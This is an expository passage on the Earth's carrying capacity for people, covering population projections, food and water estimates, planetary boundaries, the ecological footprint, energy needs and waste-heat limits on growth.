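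Even if nobody ever died again, the population would eventually level off if families stayed small. If women everywhere had an average of 1.6 children, every 100 people in the youngest generation would have 78 children, 61 grandchildren and 47 great-grandchildren, and about 355 descendants in total over all later generations. Around 3.7 billion people are now under 28, so on this rough count the world would gain another 13 billion people and level off at about 21 billion. The first half of the increase would take around 80 years.

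The demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova made a more detailed calculation in 2010, using the 9 million people who lived in Sweden in 2005. Max More reports their results in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, an essay in favour of life extension. With ordinary ageing, the population would fall by a third by 2105. If people stopped ageing at 60, so that their risk of death no longer rose with age, it would grow by 22%. If treatment began at 40 and restored the low death rates of childhood, it would grow by 47%. If only a tenth of people stopped ageing, the population would still shrink by 28%.

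*An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* explains that population growth has an upper limit whenever women have fewer than two children on average. It also points out that survival after age 100 has barely improved in 80 years, so the treatments imagined in the interview are far from the present trend.

This result depends on people not having more children when they live longer. If treatments also extended women's fertile years, a woman might raise one family at 30 and another at 90. If women would otherwise have 1.6 children each, about one extra child for every two women would be enough to remove the upper limit, even if those children were born centuries later.

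Sweden also has lower fertility than much of the world. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) quotes a simulation in which ageing nearly ends everywhere within 20 years. The simulated world population reaches 14.8 billion in 2100 instead of 10.1 billion, with a range of 11.6 to 20 billion depending on birth rates.

### Pandemics, drug resistance and the cost of care

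Health care could also fail. If survival fell back to its 1950 level, with only 70% of girls living to childbearing age, and women still had 2.2 children each, as they do today, the net reproduction rate would be 0.75 and each generation would be a quarter smaller than the last.

No recent epidemic has come close to stopping world population growth. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, but the world's population still grew by about 70 million a year. To stop growth for a single year, a pandemic would have to kill more than nine times as many people per year as COVID-19 did. AIDS killed young adults, whose deaths reduce births more than the deaths of older people do. It cut life expectancy in Botswana by more than ten years, but the country's population kept growing because its fertility was high.

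Rare disasters matter more over long periods. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity once a century would cancel out growth of 0.1% a year, which would otherwise nearly triple the population in a thousand years.

Drug resistance is a slower threat. Malaria returned to many countries in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides and the parasite to medicines. In 2024 the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that drug-resistant bacteria had directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, less than 2% of all deaths, and would cause 1.91 million in 2050. Deaths from resistance have been rising among the old and falling among young children, so resistance currently has little effect on the number of future parents. That could change if common infections became untreatable, though clean water and vaccines would still prevent many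 of them.

Funding cuts may do more harm sooner. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in 2025 that ending American aid programmes could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million children under five.

Health care uses a lot of resources, but keeping children alive takes only a small part of them. The world spends nearly $10 trillion a year on health, about a tenth of its output, and health systems produce around 5% of greenhouse gas emissions. Most of that spending is in rich countries, and much of it is on older patients. Kerala brought its infant death rate close to that of rich countries on a small budget, with vaccines, clinics and educated mothers.

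In a simulation quoted by Fight Aging!, even the wealthiest countries could not afford a treatment priced at $10,000 for each extra year of healthy life. At $5,000, they could afford it and would eventually save more on other care than they spent on the treatment, but poorer countries would struggle even with large discounts. Supplying it at $5,000 to the 1.2 billion people now over 60 would cost about $6 trillion a year, more than half of what the world spends on all health care.

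## Estimates from food, water, land and ecosystems

Every child who survives will need food and water for decades. The usual way to estimate carrying capacity, dividing the harvest by the ration each person needs, also works for water or any other resource. If several resources matter, the scarcest one sets the limit:

carrying capacity = the smallest value of (yearly supply ÷ yearly need per person)

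An island with enough food for 5,000 people and enough fresh water for 3,000 can support 3,000. The calculation gets harder if the islanders irrigate their fields, because growing more food then leaves less water to drink. If they build a desalination plant, energy may replace water as the limit.

### Scaling up from Holland

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper who built his own microscopes, made the earliest known estimate in 1679. He had seen sperm in the milt of a cod and wanted to show that one fish contained more of them than there were people on Earth. Nobody knew the world's population, so he worked out a maximum. Holland had about a million people, and he judged the world's habitable land to be 13,385 times as large. If all of it were as crowded as Holland, it would hold about 13.4 billion people.

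According to UNEP's *One Planet, How Many People?* (2012), a United Nations review of carrying capacity, van Leeuwenhoek's method works only if the sample area is already full and the same things limit population everywhere. Holland wasn't full. The same area now has nearly seven times as many people, so the method would today give about 90 billion. Holland also imported grain from the Baltic, so some of the land that supported it was in Poland, whereas the world as a whole can't import food.

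Later estimates often started from sunlight. The Dutch agronomist Cornelis de Wit calculated in 1967 that photosynthesis could feed about a trillion people if crops covered all the land. When he set aside 750 square metres for each person to live on, the figure fell to 146 billion. *Theoretical Limits to Growth* (Goff 2025) describes a 2020 calculation by Binder and colleagues, who also found that photosynthesis would be the limit. They put the maximum population above 200 billion with existing technology and in the tens of trillions with ideal technology. These maximums leave no room for other species that people might turn out to need.

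Estimates based on water are much lower. Sandra Postel, Gretchen Daily and Paul Ehrlich estimated in 1996 that people were using 54% of the river water they could reach. If use per person stayed the same, that water would be enough for about 10 billion people. But most of the water people withdraw goes to irrigation, so the limit depends on which crops farmers grow and how much water they waste.

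### How diet, waste and yield change the answer

Estimates based on cereals depend heavily on such choices. By Cohen's figures, farmers harvested about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year in the mid-2010s. A kilogram contains roughly 3,400 kilocalories, and an average person needs about 2,355 kilocalories a day, or 860,000 a year. The annual harvest therefore contained enough energy for 9.9 billion people.

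That assumes people eat every grain, but about a quarter of the world's food energy is lost or wasted between the field and the plate, and much of the cereal harvest goes to animals and industry. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that about 12% of the energy in animal feed reaches people as food. The table applies these figures to the cereal harvest. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above unless it replaces them.

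| What happens to the harvest | People it could feed |
|---|---|
| People eat all of it | 9.9 billion |
| They lose or waste a quarter | 7.4 billion |
| They also give 36% to animals and 21% to industry | 3.5 billion |
| They halve losses and waste | 4.1 billion |
| Farmers raise yields by 27% | 5.2 billion |
| People eat half of the grain that went to animals | 6.9 billion |

The third row is closest to what happened. Cereals supply a little under half of the energy people eat, so a harvest that could feed 3.5 billion people on cereals alone is about what 7.5 billion people needed alongside their other food.

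The area of cropland is the same in every row, but assuming that people will keep their present diet gives a limit barely a third as high as assuming they will eat all the grain themselves. Live Science's *How many people can Earth support?* cites a calculation that if Americans became vegetarian, the land saved could feed another 350 million people, slightly more than the country's population.

### What 94 estimates have in common

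*Reconsidering the Limits to World Population*, a 2004 paper by the economists Van den Bergh and Rietveld, compared 69 studies. Some studies gave more than one limit, making 94 in total, with a median of 7.7 billion people. With current technology, Van den Bergh and Rietveld put the lower and upper bounds at 0.65 billion and 98 billion.

The full range is far wider. UNEP counts at least six methods of estimation and attributes part of the spread to the differences between them. Some authors extrapolated from a crowded region, as van Leeuwenhoek did. Others considered a single resource, several resources separately, or several that affect one another. Authors also disagreed about which resource would run short first, what technology people would have and how well they should live. An estimate of how many people could live like Europeans on renewable resources will be much smaller than an estimate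 of how many people sunlight could feed.

These differences help to explain Cohen's finding that the estimates have spread further apart over time. Researchers have kept considering new resources, technologies and living standards, and so have asked new questions. Cohen also thinks that some estimates are more political than scientific, with high ones meant to reassure people and low ones meant to alarm them.

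The newsletter writer Tomas Pueyo finds it suspicious that the most common estimate is about 8 billion, close to the present population. He concludes that most analysts lack imagination and mistake today's problems for a permanent limit. This may be true of some recent work, but it doesn't explain the older estimates. Cohen's collection ends in 1994, when the world had fewer than 6 billion people. Half of its estimates lie between 4 and 16 billion, which means many of them allowed for a great deal of growth.

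The median is still a poor guide to the true limit, because it can change with authors' assumptions even when the Earth does not. If half the authors had assumed a vegetarian world, the median would have been higher. Van den Bergh and Rietveld warned that population forecasts for 2050 exceeded several of their combined estimates, but that warning is only as reliable as the assumptions in the studies they combined.

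### Planetary boundaries

Farming can produce enough food for everyone and still damage the soil, rivers and climate that future harvests depend on. In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed nine *planetary boundaries*, limits on how far people can safely disturb the processes that regulate the Earth. They used the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age, as their standard of safety because it is the only state of the planet known to have supported billions of people.

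Each boundary is defined by one or two measurable quantities. For climate, one of them is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which has a boundary of 350 parts per million and is now about 430. Scientists don't know exactly where the dangerous thresholds are, or whether every process has one, so they estimate a range and put the boundary at its cautious end. Crossing a boundary therefore doesn't mean that collapse has begun.

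In 2012 UNEP reported that humanity had crossed three planetary boundaries. Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, lists seven: climate, living ecosystems, land use, fresh water, nutrient flows, synthetic substances and ocean acidity. Pressure is still rising on all seven, according to Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026). Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their boundaries. The rise from three to seven overstates how fast conditions worsened, because scientists first assessed synthetic substances in 2022 and that year widened the freshwater boundary to include soil moisture.

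Ted Nordhaus co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that looks to technology to solve environmental problems. In 2012 he and two colleagues criticised the framework, arguing that six of its nine processes have no global threshold. Nitrogen fertiliser, for example, harms the rivers and coasts it washes into. Many fields in China get too much and many in Malawi get too little, so farmers in either country can't use a world total to decide how much to apply.

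Defenders of the framework answer that local damage can add up to a global problem. Even if they are right, researchers can't use a limit on the world total alone to work out how much food the world can grow. They also need to know where the damage happens.

### Feeding ten billion people within four boundaries

In *Feeding ten billion people is possible within four terrestrial planetary boundaries*, Gerten, Heck and colleagues (2020) divided the world's land into cells about 55 kilometres across at the equator and used a computer model to simulate crops, natural vegetation and water in each. Rivers connected the cells in the model, so irrigation upstream left less water for farms downstream.

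They then imposed four rules:

- Farmers abandon land in protected areas and wherever more than 5% of mammal, bird and amphibian species are threatened.
- Each continent keeps 85% of its tropical and northern forest and half of its temperate forest.
- People take no more than 25% of a river's flow in dry months and 55% in wet ones.
- Farmers cut fertiliser wherever the water running off the land would contain more than 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre.

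At first, farmers in the model followed these rules and changed nothing else. Gerten and colleagues then let them farm differently, and finally changed what people ate and wasted. The table shows how many people the food supply at each step could feed at 2,355 kilocalories per person a day.

| Step, added to those above | People fed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Farming as in 2005 | 6.7 billion | |
| Protect threatened species | 5.9 billion | −0.8 |
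| Restore forests | 5.4 billion | −0.5 |
| Leave enough water in rivers | 5.1 billion | −0.3 |
| Limit nitrogen pollution | 3.4 billion | −1.7 |
| Use more land, irrigation and fertiliser where the rules allow | 5.4 billion | +2.0 |
| Manage land, water and nutrients better | 7.8 billion | +2.4 |
| Halve food losses and waste | 8.9 billion | +1.1 |
| Eat less meat and dairy | 10.2 billion | +1.3 |

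Nitrogen accounts for about half of the loss. Better management adds the most food. It includes storing rainwater for dry spells, reducing evaporation from bare soil, installing drip irrigation and ensuring that crops take up at least 75% of the nitrogen farmers apply. Better management and moving production to places that can sustain it together provide nearly two-thirds of the recovery. The average crop yield rises by 27%, the figure used in the cereal example.

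Without the changes to diet and waste, the model feeds fewer people than are alive today. In the final step, animal products supply no more than a quarter of anyone's protein. The order of the steps also affects the size of each gain, because halving waste saves more food when the harvest is larger.

The figure of 3.4 billion is the number of people that farms could feed if farmers stopped crossing the boundaries and did nothing to make up for the lost food. It is not the Earth's carrying capacity, though people who think the world is overpopulated sometimes cite it that way. The figure of 10.2 billion is the number that farms could feed if everyone made every improvement, including abandoning fields in parts of Asia and expanding irrigation in sub-Saharan Africa, whatever the people who live there would prefer. The Middle East, the Indus basin, Indonesia and parts of Europe would then grow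 less food than they do now, and many regions would depend on imports.

When Gerten and colleagues varied some of their assumptions, more efficient livestock farming raised the total to 10.7 billion people. A diet just sufficient to prevent undernourishment would allow the food to feed about 13 billion. Warming of 1.5 to 2°C made little difference to the world total, partly because plants use water more efficiently when there is more carbon dioxide in the air.

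Their omissions may matter more. They assumed that countries would stop climate change mainly by giving up fossil fuels. If governments instead planted large areas with trees or energy crops to absorb carbon, less land would be available for food. They also left out phosphorus, a nutrient that pollutes water, as nitrogen does, and might restrict harvests as much. The United Nations expects the population to reach a size similar to their estimate this century, which leaves no margin for such problems.

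The EAT-Lancet Commission, an international group of food, health and environment scientists, published its second report in October 2025. It concluded that food production is the largest cause of five of the boundary crossings, and that the diets of the richest 30% of people cause more than 70% of the environmental damage from food. The commission recommends mostly plant foods, with modest amounts of fish, dairy and meat. It expects 9.6 billion people by 2050 and thinks they could all eat healthily, with far less damage than food causes now, if diets, farming and waste all changed. Its conclusions are similar to those of Gerten and colleagues, but the two studies aren't fully independent, because Rockström co-chaired the commission and co-wrote Gerten's paper.

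### The ecological footprint

In the early 1990s Mathis Wackernagel and William Rees devised the *ecological footprint*, which expresses many kinds of demand in a single unit. It is the area of productive land and water that people would need to supply what they use and absorb some of their waste. *Biocapacity* is the area of productive land and water that exists.

The calculation has four steps:

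1. Divide the amount of each product people use by its yield. Someone who eats 100 kilograms of wheat a year, from fields that yield 3.5 tonnes per hectare, uses about 0.03 hectares.
2. Adjust for the quality of the land. Cropland is about 2.5 times as productive as average land, so this person's wheat takes about 0.07 "global hectares", or hectares of average productivity.
3. Convert carbon dioxide from fossil fuels into the area of forest that would absorb it, after subtracting the part that the oceans take up. An average person's emissions of 4.7 tonnes a year come to about 1.6 global hectares.
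4. Add everything up and divide by biocapacity.

In 2026, people are using nature 1.73 times as fast as it can regenerate, according to Global Footprint Network's *Earth Overshoot Day 2026 falls on July 30* (2026). The organisation also expresses this as a date. Dividing 365 days by 1.73 gives 211, and the 211th day of the year is 30 July.

Carbon makes up 61% of the footprint, or about 1.06 Earths. Everything else, including food, timber, fibre and buildings, comes to about 0.67. If today's population uses 1.73 Earths, the planet could sustain 4.8 billion people living the same way. Leaving out carbon raises that number to more than 12 billion. Bradshaw and colleagues also use the footprint to argue that there are too many people, so the treatment of carbon affects their case.

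### Does the footprint measure overshoot?

Linus Blomqvist and five co-authors, including Nordhaus, criticised the footprint in 2013, pointing out that all of the overshoot comes from carbon and that the area assigned to carbon depends on how fast forests are assumed to grow. The accounts assume that forests absorb an average of about 2.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare a year, but young plantations of fast-growing trees can absorb several times as much. If forests absorbed carbon a little over three times as fast as the accounts assume, the overshoot would disappear even if emissions stayed the same.

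The date of Earth Overshoot Day is also sensitive to revised data. In 2026 Global Footprint Network raised its estimate of how much carbon the oceans absorb. This revision and some smaller corrections moved the date eight days later, while actual changes over the year moved it only two days earlier, according to *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026).

The critics' other main objection concerns cropland. The accounts measure both demand for crops and the capacity to grow them by actual harvests, so the two are always equal for the world as a whole. Farmers could be losing soil or emptying aquifers, and the accounts would still show no overshoot. In the desert town that lives on groundwater, a better pump would increase the harvest, which the accounts would record as extra biocapacity.

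Rees and Wackernagel replied that year that this makes the footprint an underestimate, because overshoot would be larger if the accounts included erosion and falling water tables. They also defended counting carbon, since people need ecosystems to absorb their waste, and emissions are building up in the air because forests and oceans can't absorb them all.

Carbon dioxide is accumulating, so the world is in overshoot in its use of the atmosphere. This limits how much fossil fuel people can burn, but it limits the population only if people have no other source of energy. The footprint is therefore reasonable evidence that the present way of life can't continue, but poor evidence for any particular sustainable population. The estimate of 12 billion, which excludes carbon, isn't reliable either, because most of the spare area is forest and pasture, and cropland has no spare capacity by definition.

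### Nordhaus and the claim that the limit has passed

In a 2018 essay for the magazine Aeon, Nordhaus rejected the idea that humanity has a fixed carrying capacity. He argued that ecologists based their idea of overshoot partly on animals in closed containers, but that people change their environment to produce more of what they need. Farmers now need much less land to feed each person than their ancestors did. In rich countries, birth rates have fallen and demand for food and other material goods has slowed, so he saw no reason to expect consumption to keep growing until it causes a collapse. He also thought that treating people like multiplying animals had encouraged harsh policies towards the poor. He accepted that climate change could do serious damage, but did not think anyone could use this risk to calculate a maximum population.

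Richard Heinberg of the Post Carbon Institute, which campaigns for an end to dependence on fossil fuels, replied a few weeks later. He argued that technology has mostly helped people use up stocks of resources faster, especially fossil fuels, and that growth achieved this way can't show that the permanent limit has risen.

Nordhaus is right that past growth disproves any fixed limit set by the farming methods of the day. But Heinberg is right that past growth doesn't prove current methods will last, though he would also need to show that renewable flows can't replace the stocks. On food, the work of Gerten and colleagues partly supports both. Almost half of the food in their model depended on crossing planetary boundaries, but known methods could more than replace it. Nordhaus's case is therefore stronger as a claim about what people could do than as a description of what they are doing.

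### Could everyone live decently within the boundaries?

Having enough food is a low standard of living, and in 2018 Daniel O'Neill and colleagues used a broader one. They divided several planetary boundaries equally among the world's people and compared each person's share with consumption per person in about 150 countries, including imports. For nitrogen, the safe total of 62 million tonnes a year came to 8.9 kilograms each for 7 billion people. With 10.2 billion people, it would be 6.1 kilograms each.

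They also checked whether each country met 11 social goals, such as adequate nutrition, secondary education and a satisfying life. No country met all the goals while staying within its share of the boundaries. Vietnam came closest, meeting six and exceeding only its share of carbon emissions. O'Neill and colleagues thought that everyone could probably have enough food, sanitation and electricity, and escape extreme poverty, without crossing the boundaries. Reaching the more ambitious goals would take two to six times the sustainable level of resources, unless countries used resources more efficiently than they do today.

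Hauke Schlesier and colleagues dropped that last condition in 2024. They listed the goods and services that a decent life requires, including housing, food, transport and health care, and calculated the environmental damage from producing them with cleaner methods. They found that more than 10 billion people could live this way within the boundaries if energy came from sources other than fossil fuels and people ate mostly plants.

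The studies are less contradictory than they look, because they considered different conditions. O'Neill and colleagues estimated the environmental impact of a good life in existing countries, with their coal plants, traffic and waste. Schlesier and colleagues estimated what the impact would be in a world designed to provide good lives. Their result is evidence that physical limits allow 10 billion people to live decently, but no country has been run that way, so it is not evidence that any government knows how to achieve this.

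How resources are shared also matters. Crelis Rammelt and colleagues calculated in 2023 that giving the poorest third of humanity enough food, water, energy, housing and transport would have raised environmental pressures by 2–26%, depending on the type of pressure. The richest 1–4% of people already caused as much pressure as this would have added.

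## Estimates from energy and heat

Schlesier and colleagues found that more than 10 billion people could live decently within planetary boundaries, but this assumes plenty of energy from non-fossil sources. How much they would need depends on what they use it for. Using energy also produces heat, which would limit human numbers even if the supply were endless.

### The energy a decent life needs

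In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues list what people need. Each person has 15 square metres of floor space in a home shared by four, 50 litres of water a day and 4 kilograms of new clothes a year. Each household has a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. People travel 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres a year, with little driving or flying. The list also covers schools, hospitals, and the energy needed to construct buildings and make goods.

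With the most efficient technology available, all this takes 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, equal to a constant 485 watts. Food and travel each use about a fifth. The figure ranges from about 410 to 580 watts between countries, mainly because of climate and how far people have to travel. Providing this for everyone in 2050 would take over 60% less energy than the world uses today, even with about 30% more people.

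These figures count *final energy*, the electricity and fuel that reach users, and leave out losses in power stations. They are probably too low, because lists of needs omit items more often than they count them twice. They also assume that builders replace every home, school and hospital with an efficient new one. When Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allowed for less advanced technology and somewhat higher living standards, their estimate rose to about 1,270 watts per person. The final energy the world uses now would supply about 26 billion people at 485 watts each, or 10 billion at 1,270.

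No country yet lives this way. In statistical comparisons, countries with high scores for health, education and income use from about 950 to more than 3,200 watts per person, including losses in power stations. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues reply that these comparisons reflect today's waste and inequality.

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* that building all the missing homes, roads and clinics by 2040 would take less than three-quarters of the energy the world uses in one year. About half of that energy would go to housing and a quarter to transport, according to Sun-Connect. A later paper, *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed*, concludes from several such studies that about a third of current final energy use would meet everyone's needs.

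These budgets assume that crops grow in sunlight. The lamps in Lunar Palace 1 would have used about 5.6 kilowatts per person to grow a full diet, more than eleven times the whole budget for a decent life.

### How long the supplies would last

In 2022, people used energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), or about 2.4 kilowatts each, based on the total in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). The table compares this rate with several possible supplies, each imagined as the world's only source.

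| Source | Amount | Compared with 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Proved reserves of coal, oil and gas | about 40,000 exajoules | 65 years' supply |
| Known uranium on land, in ordinary reactors | 8 million tonnes | 6 years' supply |
| Uranium in seawater, in breeder reactors | 4.5 billion tonnes | over 500,000 years' supply |
| Wind over land | 18–68 terawatts | 0.9–3.4 times |
| Solar panels covering 1% of land | 60 terawatts | 3 times |

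Fossil reserves are the deposits that companies can profitably extract now, so they grow when prices rise or drilling improves. BP estimated that reserves would last about 50 years for oil and gas and 139 years for coal at 2020 rates of production. Much more coal lies underground, but burning it would severely damage the climate long before it ran out.

The two figures for uranium differ so much partly because ordinary reactors use less than 1% of the energy in it. Breeder reactors turn most of the remaining uranium into fuel, but few have ever run. Nobody has extracted uranium from seawater on a large scale either.

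The range for wind comes from a 2011 study by Lee Miller and colleagues, which accounted for how each turbine slows the wind reaching others. In 2013, Kate Marvel and colleagues estimated that surface winds over all the world's land and oceans could supply more than 400 terawatts.

The solar figure is based on an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and panels that convert 20% of it. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the physical limit on conversion at about 70%, so the same area could in principle supply over three times as much. Supplying one person's 485 watts would take about 12 square metres of today's panels.

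Heinberg's objection to Nordhaus, that growth based on fossil fuels can't last, is weak as an argument about quantity, because renewable flows could supply several times the energy that fossil fuels do. Whether they will replace fossil fuels in time depends on the cost of storage, power lines and panels, and on how fast people build them.

### Why heat sets a limit

A car's engine warms the air directly, and its motion ends as heat in the brakes, tyres and air. Nearly all the energy people use becomes heat in similar ways, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. If people release extra heat, the Earth warms until it radiates that heat away as well. Balbi and Lingam's equation for this can be written as:

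warming = 288 × [(1 + heat released ÷ sunlight absorbed)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin, about 15°C. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the 20 terawatts people use today warm it by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases currently warm it far more. But if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise tenfold each century.

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from heat alone |
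|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.016% | 0.01°C |
| 180 | 1,220 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 280 | 12,200 | 10% | 7°C |
| 380 | 122,000 | 100% | 54°C |

The equation probably gives too little warming, because it leaves out effects such as melting ice and extra water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam tested it against climate simulations of heat from industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. An allowance of 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 1,220 terawatts, is 2.4 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth. Human-made greenhouse gases now add 2.7 watts per square metre, so even this allowance would change the climate about as much as those gases.

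If people accepted that much warming, 1,220 terawatts would support about 120 billion people at 10 kilowatts each, slightly less than the 11 kilowatts that Goff cites for an American. It would support about 500 billion at today's world average and about 2.5 trillion at 485 watts each. Any population limit based on heat therefore depends on the living standard and temperature that people choose to accept.

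### Energy that the Earth has already absorbed

Nuclear reactors and coal plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Wind turbines don't, because the wind's motion would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels are somewhere in between.

Suppose a solar panel covers a square metre of farmland that receives 200 watts of sunlight and reflects a quarter of it. The bare ground would absorb 150 watts. A perfectly black panel absorbs all 200, so it adds 50 watts of heat to the planet, including the heat released when people use its electricity. If the panel converts 20% of the sunlight into electricity, it supplies 40 watts. A nuclear plant supplying 40 watts would add about 120 watts of heat, because it turns only a third of its heat into electricity.

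Over the sea, which reflects about 10% of sunlight, the panel would add only 20 watts of heat. Over bright desert sand, it could add more than it does on the farm. More efficient panels would add less heat for each watt they supply.

Using sunlight therefore postpones the heat limit, but the supply of sunlight is also limited. If perfect panels captured all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would supply about 174,000 terawatts. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need that much in about 400 years. The planet would also be about 27°C warmer, because it would no longer reflect any light.

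### How long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable

Balbi and Lingam estimated how long any technological species could keep increasing its energy use on an Earth-like planet. They assumed that energy use grows at a constant rate, that all the energy ends up as heat, and that the planet's reflectivity and greenhouse gases stay the same. They considered two dangerous levels of warming. Ecological simulations suggest that warming of about 6°C would kill off so many species that ecosystems would collapse. With warming of about 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space.

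They found that with growth of 1% a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, which they date to around 1800 on Earth. Starting from today's energy use, their equation gives about 630 years until 6°C of warming and 840 until 42°C.

Changing the assumptions moves these dates little. If each unit of energy produced a tenth as much heat, growth at 1% a year could continue for another 230 years. Even blocking all sunlight would gain little time, according to Abbot and Malani (2025), because exponential growth would soon replace the missing heat. Balbi and Lingam conclude that to avoid extinction, a species must either stop increasing its energy use or move some of its industry into space.

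### From 200 billion people to 60 million billion

In a 1964 article for *New Scientist*, the British physicist John Fremlin considered how far the population could grow if heat were the only limit. The world then had about 3 billion people, and their number was doubling every 37 years. He assumed that it would keep doubling and that engineers would solve every other problem first. In his scenario, as *Time* reported it, people would give up meat, exterminate land wildlife and replace sea life with edible plankton. Giant mirrors in orbit would then warm the poles for farming, and eventually factories would make food from minerals and waste, including human corpses.

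After about 890 years there would be 60 million billion people, or 120 for every square metre of the Earth's surface, living in 2,000-storey buildings. Heat pumps would move their heat to the planet's sealed outer skin, which would glow orange-red. Goff points out that Fremlin counted only the 100 watts each body gives off, and no heat from industry. If each person released 11 kilowatts, the same total heat would allow fewer than 1% as many people. Fremlin was half joking, but he seriously warned that "if we do not choose, we shall eventually reach that limit."

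*Environmental thermodynamic limitations on global human population* (Badescu and Cathcart, 2006) repeated the exercise with cooler conditions. It also counted only body heat, and found a maximum of 300 to 1,700 trillion people, or 1,600 to 4,000 trillion with heat pumps.

In *On 10¹²* (1978), Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at an international research institute near Vienna, started instead with a trillion people and designed a world that could hold them comfortably. Two-thirds live in floating cities, and microbes fed on hydrogen make their staple food. Each person has 10 kilowatts, including 6 for manufacturing and half a kilowatt for food. Marchetti assumed machines would become about ten times as efficient, so 10 kilowatts would do as much as 100 did in 1978. Uranium from seawater would supply this population for about 1,000 years.

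A trillion people each using 10 kilowatts would release 10,000 terawatts of heat, enough to warm the planet by nearly 6°C. Marchetti proposed to cancel this warming by making the Earth's surface reflect ten percentage points more sunlight, which he called "a very easy operation". That seems too optimistic, because he wanted cities to cover only a tenth of the globe, and even perfectly reflective roofs across that area would raise the surface's average reflectivity by about 8.5 points.

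| Estimate | People | Heat per person | Total heat compared with absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% allowance | 120 billion | 10 kilowatts | 1% |
| Marchetti | 1 trillion | 10 kilowatts | 8% |
| Badescu and Cathcart, no heat pumps | 300–1,700 trillion | 0.1 kilowatts | 25–140% |
| Fremlin | 60,000 trillion | 0.1 kilowatts | about 50 times |

Binder and colleagues, whose estimates of over 200 billion and tens of trillions of people appeared earlier, used a model to work out what would run out first. In the model, people depend on plants and share water and nutrients with them, and sunlight used for electricity isn't available for crops. If technology improves only in some respects, phosphorus can run short before photosynthesis sets the limit. Wikenigma's *Human population limits* quotes their caution that these numbers are neither desirable nor a natural equilibrium.

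Body heat matters less in a world fed by crops than in Fremlin's, because it comes from sunlight that the Earth has already absorbed. At 485 watts each, 200 billion people would need about 97 terawatts for everything except food, well within the 1% allowance. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need 2,000 terawatts and exceed it. So with today's technology, food limits how many people can live modestly, while heat could be the first limit on how many can live like Americans.

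### Murphy's argument against endless economic growth

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, used the heat limit to argue that economic growth must end. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he noted that American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. If world energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Innovation Toronto reports that Murphy meant this to show that growth in energy use has to stop, not as a prediction.

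The economy might still grow if people got more value from each unit of energy. Since 1950 it has grown faster than energy use. Murphy replies that efficiency has physical limits, and his example in *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022) is lighting. LEDs are about 1,000 times as efficient as candles, but they already turn about 30% of their electricity into light, so their efficiency can only roughly triple.

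That leaves goods and services that need hardly any extra energy, such as better software, medicine or music. Murphy argues that if these made up nearly all of the economy, energy would become so cheap that one person could buy all of it, and everything else would stop. He concludes that energy must always keep some minimum share of the economy. This is unconvincing, because air is also finite and indispensable, yet it costs nothing and nobody has cornered the supply. Its price would rise as soon as anyone tried. Murphy accepts that knowledge and quality of life could keep improving with constant energy use, but he calls this development instead of growth. Economists would count much of it as growth, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

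Abbot and Malani, a geophysicist and an economist, quantify the reply. Growth in energy use equals population growth plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by about 1.5% a year, income per person by about 1.7% and output per unit of energy by about 1.2%, so energy use grew by about 2.1% a year. If output per unit of energy kept growing by 1.2% a year and the population stayed constant, incomes could rise at the same rate with no extra energy.

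But if that improvement continued for a thousand years, it would multiply the value produced from each unit of energy by about 150,000. More efficient lamps and engines can't provide nearly that much, so almost all of the increase would have to come from things whose value has little to do with energy. This wouldn't violate any law of physics, but 55 years of data give little reason to expect it.

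Abbot and Malani also modelled how invention might change. The results depended heavily on how quickly new improvements get harder to find, which they expressed as a single number. The economy never reached the heat limit at 0.9, but it reached it in less than 200 years at 1.1 and in less than 100 at 2.5, a typical estimate across industries. Published estimates run from 0.9 to 7.2, so the model can't be used to date the limit. The early dates also depend on assuming that output keeps growing at its past rate, with extra energy making up for any shortage of ideas, when growth would probably slow.

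Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, assume that waste heat damages the economy gradually. Growth in their model eventually slows to the rate at which output per unit of heat improves, which they put at 0.4% a year. If that improvement stopped, the economy would stagnate. They held saving habits constant, although people facing such damage would have good reason to invest more in preventing it.

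### What a physical ceiling means for real populations

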